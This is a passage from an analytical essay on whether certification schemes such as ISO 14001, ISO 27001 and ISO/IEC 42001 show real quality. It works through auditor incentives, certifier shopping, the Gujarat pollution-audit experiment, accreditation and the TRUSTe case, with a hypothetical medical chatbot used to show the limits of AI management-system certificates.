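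How seriously a plant applies the standard also seems to matter. When researchers separated certified facilities by the quality of their implementation, those that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental performance than uncertified facilities. Poor implementers did not differ significantly from uncertified facilities, and neither did certified facilities as a whole. Good implementers may have had better managers from the start, so the comparison doesn't prove that ISO 14001 caused their results. Both kinds of plant hold the same certificate, so an outsider can't use it to tell them apart.

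*Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (Boiral, 2007) examined how people inside organisations dealt with outside pressure to adopt the standard when internal support for it varied. ISO 14001 often seemed to be a "rational myth", something organisations committed to superficially because it looked reasonable. But organisations adapted the standard in different ways, and its effect on practices and performance could be ambiguous.

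The standard can also plausibly do good when managers take it seriously. Ferrón Vílchez (2016) notes that it encourages companies to assess their use of energy and resources and to analyse costs over a product's whole life. A manager who measures energy use for the first time may well find waste worth cutting, even without a strict auditor, but only if they want to know the result.

The studies suggest that ISO 14001 has some value, but that a certificate is not a reliable sign of a clean plant. The standard most likely helps companies that already intend to improve, particularly where the law sets them a definite target.

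### ISO 27001 and the missing breach figures

For information security, the obvious question is whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches. Most of the research instead asks whether they make more money.

Several studies compare a company's share price around the day it announces its certificate with the price expected from the rest of the market. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value of the firm* (Deane and colleagues, 2019) examined 111 announcements and found a positive and statistically significant reaction, which varied with the company's industry, its size and the date of certification. Özmen and colleagues review two earlier studies, of 32 American companies and of 25 companies in Europe and the United States, that found no significant benefit. These results may not conflict, because studies this small can easily miss a modest effect.

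A share price measures what investors believe. They may expect fewer breaches, or expect the certificate to win contracts. They could be wrong about both, since they cannot inspect a company's security any better than its customers can.

Research on company accounts is more favourable but has a similar limit. Özmen and colleagues cite a study of 143 listed American companies in which certification was associated with higher profitability and labour productivity. In another study, certification did not fully protect companies from a share price crash after a breach, though it might soften the market's reaction. A softer reaction would help shareholders but do little for patients whose records had already been stolen.

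Surveys of certificate holders can't show whether certified companies are safer, because they have no uncertified group for comparison. Mirtsch and colleagues, for example, asked 125 German companies certified to ISO 27001 about their motives, the effects they had noticed and the obstacles they had met. Their answers help explain why companies adopt the standard.

Studies that start from breaches have the opposite problem. A student thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major data breaches and identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas most relevant to preventing them. This may help a security manager decide what to fix first, but estimating whether certification reduces risk also requires knowing how many certified and uncertified organisations were not breached. If a quarter of the victims held certificates, and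 only a tenth of similar companies were certified, then certified companies were breached more often than uncertified ones. If half of similar companies were certified, they were breached less often.

Simple comparisons can also mislead because companies often invest in security after an attack, which could make well-protected companies look more prone to attack. Researchers who surveyed Israeli companies used answers about a cybersecurity directive to isolate differences in protection that did not result from earlier attacks. They found that adopting more security controls reduced the likelihood of a breach. As with Cyber Essentials, there is better evidence that the controls work than that the certificate adds any benefit.

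### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of an AI company

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001, its first standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. It shares its structure with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001. Its main requirements, in clauses 4 to 10, cover the organisation's context, leadership, planning, support, operation, performance evaluation and improvement. An annex lists controls on matters such as policy, roles, data, transparency and supplier relations.

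The X-ray company would have to assess the risks of its AI systems, decide how to treat those risks, and assess how a system could affect individuals, groups and society. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of three sets of rules for AI, the standard leaves the definition of unacceptable or high risk to the context, contracts or the law. If no contract or law limits how many urgent X-rays the software may miss, the company sets the limit.

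The standard leaves other technical decisions open too. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way to score AI risks, notes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not classify the ways AI systems fail or provide a method for scoring a particular system's risk. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI that controls physical machines, notes that the standard does not assign security levels to a system's components. Two companies with very different safety limits and tests could therefore both conform.

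*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the certificate attests that the organisation has a documented and audited process for identifying and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is "safe, lawful or fair". It may still count as evidence of due care if someone sues the company for negligence. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the certificate also does not establish whether the company complies with the EU AI Act, because it covers an organisation's management and not the technical properties of individual systems.

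Some certificate holders claim more than this. Integral Ad Science told customers its certificate further demonstrates that its use of AI is "safe, responsible and transparent". The auditors may have found a well-run company, but the standard contains no test that could establish that its AI is safe.

Several well-known organisations hold the certificate. The AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an online reference, reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received one in January 2025. ISO did not publish dedicated rules for the bodies that issue these certificates until six months later. The handbook also lists IBM's Granite (a family of AI models), the automation company UiPath and Changi Airport. An airport is more likely to be managing AI that it uses than developing models, so these certificates probably cover very different activities. A buyer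 has to read a certificate's scope statement to find out which models and activities it covers.

There is no good figure for how many companies have followed them. GlobalSTD's summary of the 2024 survey covers 16 standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for applications built on language models, calls the evidence on adoption thin because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025. In research by BSI, a British certification body that sells these certificates, 26 per cent of organisations said they were taking steps to align with the standard. That could mean anything from holding a few meetings to preparing for an audit, so the figure shows interest rather than a certification rate.

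### How a conforming company can sell a failing model

Suppose the certificate covers the company's chatbot. The company identifies dangerous advice about doses as the most serious risk and decides that the chatbot may give such advice in answer to at most 1 per cent of test questions. Engineers ask it 1,000 questions and find six dangerous answers, a rate of 0.6 per cent. Managers discuss the result, record their reasons and approve the release. The auditor reads the risk assessment and the test report, interviews the engineers and confirms that the right manager signed. The auditor finds no nonconformities, and the company gets its certificate.

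The hospital then runs its own safety test, also with a limit of 1 per cent. Its testers write the way patients do, spreading a question over several messages and mentioning other medicines only later. The chatbot gives dangerous advice in 14 of 200 conversations, or 7 per cent, so it clearly fails.

The engineers had tested only single, complete questions, and the standard did not require them to test longer conversations. Nobody lied to the auditor, and the auditor did the job properly. This is another case of means-ends decoupling. An auditor with experience of chatbots might have asked about longer conversations, but another auditor could have followed the standard equally well without thinking to ask.

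The certificate becomes more useful once the hospital reports the failure, because the company then has to investigate, correct the cause and consider whether its other products have the same weakness. At the next surveillance audit, the auditor can ask to see what the company did. If it ignored the report, that is a nonconformity, and it could eventually lose its certificate. A management system can therefore make a company respond to a known problem, even though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will find the problem in the first place.

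One remedy is to report on the company and the system separately. CEDAR-42001 leaves the auditor's finding on conformity unchanged and adds a diagnosis of how well the system itself is protected. The hospital would then learn both that the company conforms and that its chatbot is weak in long conversations. The proposal applies the method to a past incident involving a Cruise robotaxi. This can show that the method produces a sensible description, but it is weak evidence that the method would have predicted the incident, because what had gone wrong was already known.

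### When a process standard is the better choice

For some products, auditing the company is pointless because a test like the hospital's is so much more informative. A buyer who wants to know whether an online shop has a common database flaw, for example, should have someone test the shop, because security specialists agree on what the flaw is and how to look for it.

Nobody has a comparable test for every dangerous thing a chatbot might say to a patient. A certifier could pick 1,000 questions and set a pass mark, but developers would soon learn to pass, and the certificate would discourage them from looking for dangers the questions left out. Requiring a company to keep looking for dangers is less precise, but closer to what the hospital needs. The vaguer requirement is also easier to fake, which is Wijen's trade-off again.

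Management certificates are also better suited to products that change often. A product certificate covers the version the auditor examined, and under Malta's scheme a material change to the system meant another audit. The X-ray company may update its chatbot every month. A management certificate remains valid through these updates as long as the company keeps following its procedures. This is convenient for the company, and it is of some use to the hospital if the procedures include a serious test of each new version.

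The hospital can make sure that they do by writing its own test into the contract, with long conversations and a limit of 1 per cent, and requiring the company to run it before every update. The auditor would then have a definite requirement to check, and the certificate would give the hospital some assurance that the company repeats the test when no customer is watching. The American plants in the Green Clubs study were in roughly this situation, because the government set the limits and the management system helped companies to meet them. This approach works only if the contract is within the audit's scope, and small buyers may lack the knowledge or bargaining power to ask for such a test.

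An auditor who wants to examine the system itself also has intermediate options. The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, works like a detailed questionnaire. An assessor uses it to go through the technical characteristics of one application step by step and request evidence that the application is trustworthy. The assessor therefore examines the chatbot much more directly than under ISO/IEC 42001, and the industry doesn't have to agree on a single pass mark. But the result depends more on the assessor's judgement, so two competent assessors might disagree about the same chatbot.

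The argument for process standards depends on the assumption that companies with good procedures will have fewer serious failures, even when nobody can specify those failures in advance. Researchers could test this for ISO 14001 because American factories, certified or not, had to report their emissions to the government. *Bolstering Private-Sector Environmental Management*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, called for reliable measures of companies' environmental performance when only about 15,000 organisations had registered under the standard. To test the assumption for ISO/IEC 42001, researchers would need certified and uncertified developers to report their failures under the same definitions, preferably starting before the first certification audits.

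## What happens when the audited company chooses and pays its auditor

The auditor in the chatbot example did the job properly. Suppose another auditor finds that the engineers skipped most of the required approvals, which should count as a major nonconformity. The company hints that it will look for a new auditor if the certificate doesn't arrive soon. The auditor could call the problem minor and keep the client.

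Let *f* be the fee the auditor gains by passing a weak client, *V* the value of the future business it would lose if this came to light, and *d* the probability that it does. Leniency pays when

*f* > *d* × *V*

Suppose an auditor would earn a €20,000 fee by being lenient but lose €500,000 in future business if exposed. Leniency is profitable if the chance of exposure is below 4 per cent, the point at which the expected loss equals the fee. At 2 per cent the expected loss is €10,000, and at 10 per cent it is €50,000.

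An auditor can have a stronger incentive to be lenient than this calculation suggests. A strict auditor might lose €60,000 in fees over the three-year term of a management certificate, which raises the break-even chance of exposure to 12 per cent. An auditor can also lose its reputation only once, however many weak clients it passes. If it passes 25, it collects €500,000, as much as it stands to lose. Even with a 10 per cent chance of exposure for each client, it has about a 7 per cent chance of never being found out.

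The condition simplifies one in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010), which models the agencies that rate bonds and similar investments. The company that issues the investment pays for the rating, and the agency inflates it if the fee exceeds the expected loss from damage to its reputation. An agency that hides bad news gets caught only if the investment is bad and then defaults. Exposing the auditor of the X-ray software would take more steps. The software would have to fail, the hospital would have to notice, and somebody would have to trace the failure to something the auditor should have reported. If each step has a 30 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, *d* is only 2.7 per cent.

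### Shopping for a certifier

A weak company doesn't need a dishonest auditor if it can try several honest ones. Suppose each of five certifiers would pass it with a probability of 0.2, and their decisions are independent. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

Certification shopping means trying several certifiers or choosing the one expected to be most lenient. It makes a certificate less informative even if no certifier lowers its standards. Suppose half of all applicants are weak, and each examination passes 95 per cent of sound applicants and 20 per cent of weak ones. If every company applies once, about 17 per cent of the certified companies are weak. If every company keeps trying until it passes or has failed five times, the share rises to about 40 per cent.

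The assumption that auditors' results are independent does not always hold. Two of the payment-card scanners described earlier shared a technology, so a merchant that failed one would have gained nothing by trying the other. Trying several auditors can also be expensive. At €20,000 an attempt, the weak company would spend about €67,000 on average before it passed or gave up.

Bond issuers could shop for ratings much more cheaply than companies can shop for certificates. According to Bolton and colleagues, an issuer typically paid an agency only if the agency published its rating, so the issuer could see a proposed rating, reject it and go elsewhere. A company seeking a certificate can save money by asking consultants which auditors are easy to satisfy. If one of five certifiers is lenient, the company can go to that one, however strict the other four are.

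When certifiers keep failures secret, a seller can safely start with a demanding certifier and move to an easier one if it fails. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2008) analyses this strategy. Buyers see only the last certificate, but they could allow for this shopping if they knew about the failed attempts.

### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

An honest certifier may still tell buyers very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) studied certifiers that learn a product's quality and decide what to publish. In a range of settings, a certifier without competitors earns the most by revealing only whether the product meets a minimum standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

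Suppose products' values to buyers are spread evenly between zero and €100,000, and checking them costs nothing. If the certifier publishes each product's exact value, its most profitable fee is €25,000. Only sellers of the better half of products will pay that, so the certifier earns an average of €12,500 across all sellers. Now suppose it passes every product worth more than zero, and buyers treat uncertified products as worthless. Every seller then needs the certificate. Certified products sell for their average value of €50,000, and the certifier can charge nearly all of that. It earns about four times as much as it did by publishing exact values, but buyers learn almost nothing about which products are better.

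A certifier has less reason to tell buyers anything if they assume the worst about uncertified products. That assumption makes little sense while certificates are rare. Most honest websites in Edelman's study, for example, had no seal. The assumption would become more realistic if large buyers refused all uncertified AI systems, so a purchasing rule that brings a scheme more applicants could also weaken the certifier's reason to inform buyers.

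The example also takes quality as given. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) let the seller choose it. The certifier then improves quality, because better-informed buyers give the seller a reason to make a better product, but quality stays below the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed.

Many voluntary labels reveal only that a product passed. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen compare two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the energy use and expected cost. The use of pass-only labels fits Lizzeri's result but doesn't prove that certifiers are protecting their profits, since a simple label is also easier for shoppers to use.

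Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know. But the certifiers in that model follow the disclosure rules they announce, so the result gives little reassurance to a buyer who suspects them of lying.

### When buyers know which certifiers are lenient

Letting the seller choose its certifier does less harm if buyers know how strict each certifier is. In *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006), a tougher certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval persuades more buyers or lets the seller charge more.

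Suppose the known drawbacks of an X-ray product, including its price, outweigh its known benefits to a hospital by €10,000. Its hidden quality could add or subtract up to €50,000, with every value in that range equally likely, and neither the company nor the hospital knows the actual value. A certifier that rejects only the worst fifth of such products is strict enough, because the hidden quality of those it approves is worth €10,000 on average and the hospital breaks even. If the known drawbacks outweigh the benefits by €30,000, the company needs a certifier that rejects the worst 60 per cent, or it could cut its price by €20,000 and use the more lenient certifier.

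Some evidence from technical standard setting suggests that companies with less attractive products choose tougher certifiers or make larger concessions to buyers, the reverse of what critics of certifier shopping fear. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2005) compared nearly 60 bodies that endorse technical standards. The bodies friendlier to a technology's owners tended to deal with more mature technologies and demanded fewer concessions from the owners, such as free use of their patents. This link between friendliness and concessions was weaker where a body had few rivals.

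The users of technical standards are often companies with engineers and lawyers who can find out how a standards body works, while the shoppers who trusted TRUSTe knew much less. The model also assumes that certifiers exist at every level of strictness and that buyers interpret each one's approval correctly. A hospital that asks only whether a supplier is certified, and not by whom, gives the supplier no reason to choose a strict certifier.

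Bolton and colleagues assume that only some investors understand the rating agencies' incentives, while others take ratings at face value. If there are enough trusting investors, two truthful agencies can serve the market worse than one. When one agency reports good news and the other bad, the issuer buys only the good rating and sells to the trusting investors at too high a price.

Competition can be better in the basic model, since two truthful agencies do better than a single agency that inflates its ratings. The comparison also rests on the strong assumptions that the cost of a lost reputation is mostly fixed in advance and that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied. In a two-period version where future profits determine that cost, a single agency always does at least as well as two.

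The model also suggests why a popular reform, making issuers pay before they see the rating, might disappoint. Paying upfront removes the agency's reason to inflate the rating, but issuers can still hide bad ratings unless agencies have to publish every one. With both rules in place, an agency that is paid whatever it finds may stop doing careful work, so somebody also has to check its methods.

### The Gujarat experiment

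*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens in practice when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had introduced compulsory yearly audits for highly polluting plants in 1996. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured the pollutants in its waste water and boiler fumes, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

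The system's formal safeguards required audit teams to requalify every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

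The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw placed 233 plants under new rules, and the other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, repeating a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.

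In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some of the plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates, the fine particles in boiler fumes, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the back-checks were over it. About 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (75 to 100 per cent of it), compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant.

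The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the plants assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it, so better auditors joining the experiment cannot explain the reduction. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, as auditors still placed 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with only 14 per cent of readings in back-checks.

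About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be chance.

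This pattern probably arose because plants only slightly over the pollution limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator seldom threatened to close those plants or cut off their power, but it took such steps in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the change in reporting, because it depends partly on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimate dropped to 0.11 standard deviations. They preferred to leave the readings uncapped because those plants had a record of violations. They estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but called these figures "far from definitive".

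### Which part of the treatment worked

The new rules introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment at a higher rate and back-checks all at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately.

The researchers also expected some parts to have little effect on their own. An auditor who got a higher fee without back-checks could keep the extra money or return some of it to the plant. With back-checks alone, plants could still hire the auditor with the most lenient reputation. Random assignment at the old fee would have left auditors too little money to take the measurements. A larger experiment that tested each part separately might therefore have found little effect from any of them, even though the combination worked.

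Reported pollution at plants under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but it began at all the plants under the new rules at the same time, so another change at that moment could have caused the jump.

Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks had an effect of their own. Auditors with a recently back-checked client reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those plants too.

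Copying only the most convenient part, such as collecting fees centrally, would give no good reason to expect an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

### When reputation keeps an auditor honest

Defenders of client-paid auditing reply that an auditor would lose more from a ruined reputation than any one client could pay it. The accounting firm Andersen lost its public credibility and collapsed after falsely certifying the accounts of the energy company Enron. *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (Strausz, 2004) shows when the fear of such a loss is strong enough to prevent bribery.

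In the model, product quality is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they believe a product is worth. They discover its true quality after buying it and never again trust a certifier that lied. If checking costs nothing and the certifier charges 0.25, the price that earns a monopolist the most, half of the sellers apply and the certifier's average profit is 0.125 per period. The seller of a worthless product would pay up to 0.75 for a certificate of perfect quality. The certifier stays honest only if its future profits are worth at least 0.75 today, which is six times its average profit per period.

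If two certifiers shared the market equally at the same price, each would have half as much future business to protect, so its future profits would have to be worth twelve periods of its average profit. Strausz concludes that honest certification tends towards monopoly and needs prices well above cost, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge. In Gujarat's old audit market, by contrast, many auditors competed and charged less than the work cost.

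After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required accounting firms to separate auditing from consulting. Strausz also warns that this may weaken honesty by reducing the future income an auditor would lose if exposed. The effect depends on who the consulting is for. Work for other clients adds to *V*, because exposure would put it at risk, but work for the client under audit adds to *f*, because the auditor could lose it by writing a strict report.

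The model's least realistic assumption for AI is that buyers always discover a false certificate. If they discovered only one in ten, a monopolist's future profits would have to be worth sixty periods' average profit, instead of six, to keep it honest. Strausz acknowledges that imperfect detection would require a more complicated model. Pollrich and Wagner argue in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that a certifier could reduce the temptation to sell false certificates by reporting less precisely. If the certificate shows only "pass", for example, nobody can buy a perfect score. This gives honest certifiers a reason to publish less, although buyers may be unable to distinguish them from certifiers that have found out very little.

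Reputation also protects buyers only if auditors are known for accuracy among the people who influence which auditor is hired. In Gujarat the plants hired their own auditors, so a reputation for leniency could bring in business. Duflo and colleagues report some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged more even there, but this clearly wasn't enough to keep audits accurate across the market. They expect reputation to work better when a few large auditors dominate, but note that recent American experience shows the limits of relying on it without a regulator.

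Leniency towards a large client can be profitable even for an auditor with a valuable reputation. If one client in the first example paid €200,000 instead of €20,000, the chance of exposure would have to reach 40 per cent before strictness became more profitable. Bolton and colleagues likewise find that an agency is more inclined to inflate ratings for an issuer that brings it a lot of business. They also expect more inflated ratings in boom times, when fewer failures expose bad ratings and more investors take ratings on trust. An AI auditor would face a similar temptation if sales of new systems grew faster than buyers learnt about the failures of old ones.

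Reputation is most likely to keep auditors honest where failures are easy to trace, buyers care who issued the certificate, and no single client matters much to the auditor. An AI certifier should have to show that these conditions hold before asking buyers to rely on its reputation.

### What would carry over to a voluntary scheme

A plant in Gujarat that disliked its assigned auditor could not legally replace it or skip the audit. About 30 per cent of plants submitted no report in a given year anyway, and the new rules did not clearly change that share. In a voluntary scheme, a company can move to another certifier or give up its certificate, so a strict auditor may lose the client.

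Paying auditors centrally would not remove the pressure to be lenient. Suppose a certification body has 100 clients, each paying €20,000 a year, and assigns them at random to auditors on fixed salaries. The auditors gain nothing by being lenient. But if 30 weak clients leave because the audits are strict, the body loses €600,000 a year, and its managers have a reason to ask for gentler audits. A body with another source of income could resist more easily. Malta's authority had public funding, but it left applicants to choose and pay their auditors.

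Random assignment works best when companies can't turn to a rival scheme. IASME alone runs Cyber Essentials, so it could assign assessors at random to applicants for the Plus certificate, and a supplier that needed one for a contract would have little choice but to accept. Random assignment would be harder to introduce for ISO/IEC 42001, because companies choose among competing certification bodies. A body that adopted it alone would give weak clients a reason to leave, so accreditation bodies would need to require it of all certification bodies.

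Stahl and Strausz (2012), in *Certification in Concentrated Markets*, argue that the seller rather than the buyer should order the audit, because a seller's decision to have its product examined signals quality, while a buyer's decision only gets the product inspected. Their comparison holds other things equal, so it doesn't settle what to do about an auditor who wants to please the seller. A scheme could keep the signal by letting companies decide whether to apply, but not who examines them.

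Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy, since companies could still choose their auditors. In the first example, the auditor had a 2 per cent chance of exposure. If the scheme repeated a fifth of all audits and the repeats caught half of the false passes they checked, that chance would rise to about 12 per cent, well above the break-even point of 4 per cent. Full repeats would add about €4,000 to the cost of each €20,000 audit. However, back-checks would deter false passes only if the scheme punished the auditors it caught or told buyers about them.

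The second check also has to measure the same thing as the first. This should be easier for some AI tests than for pollution, because a second auditor can put the same questions to the same version of a chatbot, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. A judgement about whether managers took a risk assessment seriously is much harder to repeat. Two careful auditors could disagree, and a bonus for agreement might encourage each to write what they expected the other to write.

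Honest reports would also need to have consequences. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cut their pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. A company that fails a voluntary audit usually loses only the certificate, which matters little unless a customer or regulator insists on one.

The Gujarat results can't show how many companies would leave a voluntary scheme that adopted these rules. A scheme could find out by assigning auditors to a random half of its applicants, back-checking both halves, and counting withdrawals and false passes. If mainly weak companies left, the certificate would become more useful to buyers, but the scheme would earn less. If sound companies also left because of the cost or delay, the scheme could end up with as few applicants as Malta's AI programme.

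## Who checks the auditors, and what a wrong certificate costs them

Gujarat's auditors faced back-checks because researchers arranged them. In ordinary certification, auditors are checked by the certification body they work for and the accreditation body that recognises it. Neither normally repeats an audit to see whether it gets the same result.

### From the auditor to the accreditor

Suppose the company with the medicines chatbot has hired a body to certify it against ISO/IEC 42001. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, that body must make sure its auditors are competent and have someone who didn't do the audit decide on the certificate. The Philippine privacy regulator, the National Privacy Commission (2024), includes ISO/IEC 17021-1 in its own certification requirements because the standard sets criteria for a certifier's competence,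 consistency and impartiality.

The same rules apply to a body that certifies quality management in bakeries. An auditor with twenty years in factories may be very good at tracing a missing approval but not know that a chatbot can handle single questions well and long conversations badly. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, addresses this gap with additional requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that certifiers' staff need specific competence criteria because the market is new.

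A certificate from before July 2025 may still rest on a good audit, since a careful certification body could find auditors who understood AI without being required to. But there were no common criteria for judging their competence. The new standard governs only how certifiers work. It doesn't add a safety test to ISO/IEC 42001, so a better auditor could still find that the chatbot company conforms.

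An accreditation body examines the certification body's files and staff records, then sends an assessor to watch some of its auditors at work. These witnessed audits can expose an auditor who doesn't understand the standard. They are much worse at exposing leniency, because the auditor knows the assessor is watching. If a certification body carries out 400 audits a year and an assessor watches four, its auditors could be lenient in the other 396. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors didn't know which of their readings someone would repeat in a back-check.

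Accreditation bodies review one another so that buyers in one country can accept certificates issued under another country's accreditor. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025) notes that the new AI standard can serve as the criteria for accreditation or for this peer assessment. Peer review should catch an accreditor that approves anyone who applies, but reviewers have a reason to be lenient because they will be reviewed in turn. Accreditors also earn part of their income from fees paid by the certification bodies they supervise, so they have the same payment problem as those bodies. The problem is milder in the European Union, where each country has a single national accreditor and certification bodies have less opportunity to shop around.

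The complaints process is the only part of the system that starts with a failure in use. When the hospital's test finds dangerous advice in 7 per cent of conversations, the hospital can complain to the company, then to the certification body, and then to the accreditor if the certification body does nothing. The certification body can demand corrections, narrow the certificate's scope, suspend it or withdraw it. The accreditor has similar powers over the certification body. This process depends on somebody noticing the failure, and confidentiality rules may prevent the hospital from ever learning what the investigation found.

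An unaccredited certificate is worth as much as the reputation of the firm that issued it. In the payment-card experiment, the four scanning companies approved by the industry council made the test shop fix an average of 13.5 faults before they passed it, and the two without approval made it fix six. The rules called for 26. Six companies are too few to prove anything, but the result fits the expectation that supervision removes some of the worst checking and leaves plenty of mediocre checking in place.

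A buyer should also look at what the accreditation covers. A certification body may be accredited for ISO 9001 but issue AI certificates that its accreditation doesn't cover. The hospital could learn more about the chatbot from a specialist laboratory's unaccredited report than from an accredited certificate, but if the laboratory did poor work, the hospital would have no supervisor to complain to.

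### What changes the number of violations an auditor reports

Supervision of this kind treats competent auditors as interchangeable. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) tested whether they are, using the records of one of the world's largest social auditing firms. The firm checks factories for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits on behalf of the brands that buy from them. The data covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

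Every factory in the sample had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare audits of the same factory. They also allowed for how many times the firm had already visited. The firm told them that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it is unlikely to have sent stricter auditors to worse factories.

| Difference between audits of the same factory | Violations reported |
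|---|---|
| A team member had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent paid, not the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The most trained member had taken seven more of the firm's courses | about one more per audit |
| The longest-serving member had five years at the firm, not one | about a fifth more |
| An all-female team, compared with an all-male one | 6% more |
| A mixed team, compared with an all-male one | 7% more |
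| A team member had a graduate degree | no clear difference |
| The visit was unannounced | no clear difference |

The figure for experience is approximate because it is calculated from the study's rounded coefficients. The effect also tapers off. Short and colleagues suggest that auditors first learn where to look and later become more willing to let small matters pass.

The difference linked to payment is surprisingly small compared with the effect in Gujarat, where a new system cut false reports by about 80 per cent, though the two studies measure different things and their percentages aren't directly comparable. A plausible reason is that plants in Gujarat chose their auditors as well as paying them. In the factory data, the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that disliked a report could not easily switch auditors. If that is the explanation,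 letting companies replace their auditors does more harm than having them pay for the audits.

The study has no back-checks, so nobody knows how many violations each factory really had. A returning auditor might report fewer because familiarity has made them less attentive, or because the managers have fixed the problems that auditor reported last time. Short and colleagues take higher counts as a sign of fuller reporting, which is reasonable for blocked exits and less certain for matters of judgement. They say they can't identify the mechanism behind any of the differences.

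Even so, several remedies are cheap. A certification body can rotate and train its auditors without changing who pays. Few certification bodies seemed to be considering this. Managers at auditing firms told the researchers that they chose teams mostly based on logistics, and some liked sending the same person back because the audit went faster.

### Wrong from the start, or overtaken by events

In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, weeks after auditors had certified it to SA8000, a standard for working conditions. According to Short and colleagues, locked emergency exits and barred windows trapped some of them. A manager can unlock a door on the morning of an audit and lock it again that evening. Bars on windows are harder to hide, and it is unlikely that anyone fitted them all in the few weeks between the audit and the fire. The barred windows are therefore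 better evidence than the locked exits that the certificate was wrong when it was issued.

Most failures of certified companies come with no such clue. Suppose a fifth of the companies with a security certificate are weak, and that each year a weak company has a 20 per cent chance of a serious breach and a sound one has a 5 per cent chance. Of every 1,000 certified companies, 40 weak ones and 40 sound ones would then suffer a breach in a year. A buyer who hears that a company was breached should raise the estimated chance that it was weak from 20 to 50 per cent. That is a good reason to review the audit, but it doesn't prove that the auditor did a bad job.

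An investigator then has to find out when the fault began. If the auditor visited in March and the chatbot company dropped its safety tests in May, the certificate was right when issued, and the auditor should have caught the change at the next surveillance visit. If the company had never run the tests, the auditor either missed this or ignored it. Auditors work from samples, so even if the certificate was wrong from the start, the auditor may not be to blame.

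### TRUSTe's missed reviews

The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, took legal action against TRUSTe over its own conduct rather than that of the sites it had approved. In November 2014, the agency alleged that TRUSTe had told the public it recertified every seal holder each year but had failed to do so in more than 1,000 cases between 2006 and January 2013. It also objected that TRUSTe had let clients keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit business in 2008.

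TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, expressed regret but called the problems isolated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). TRUSTe said it had missed less than 10 per cent of the total reviews, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn.

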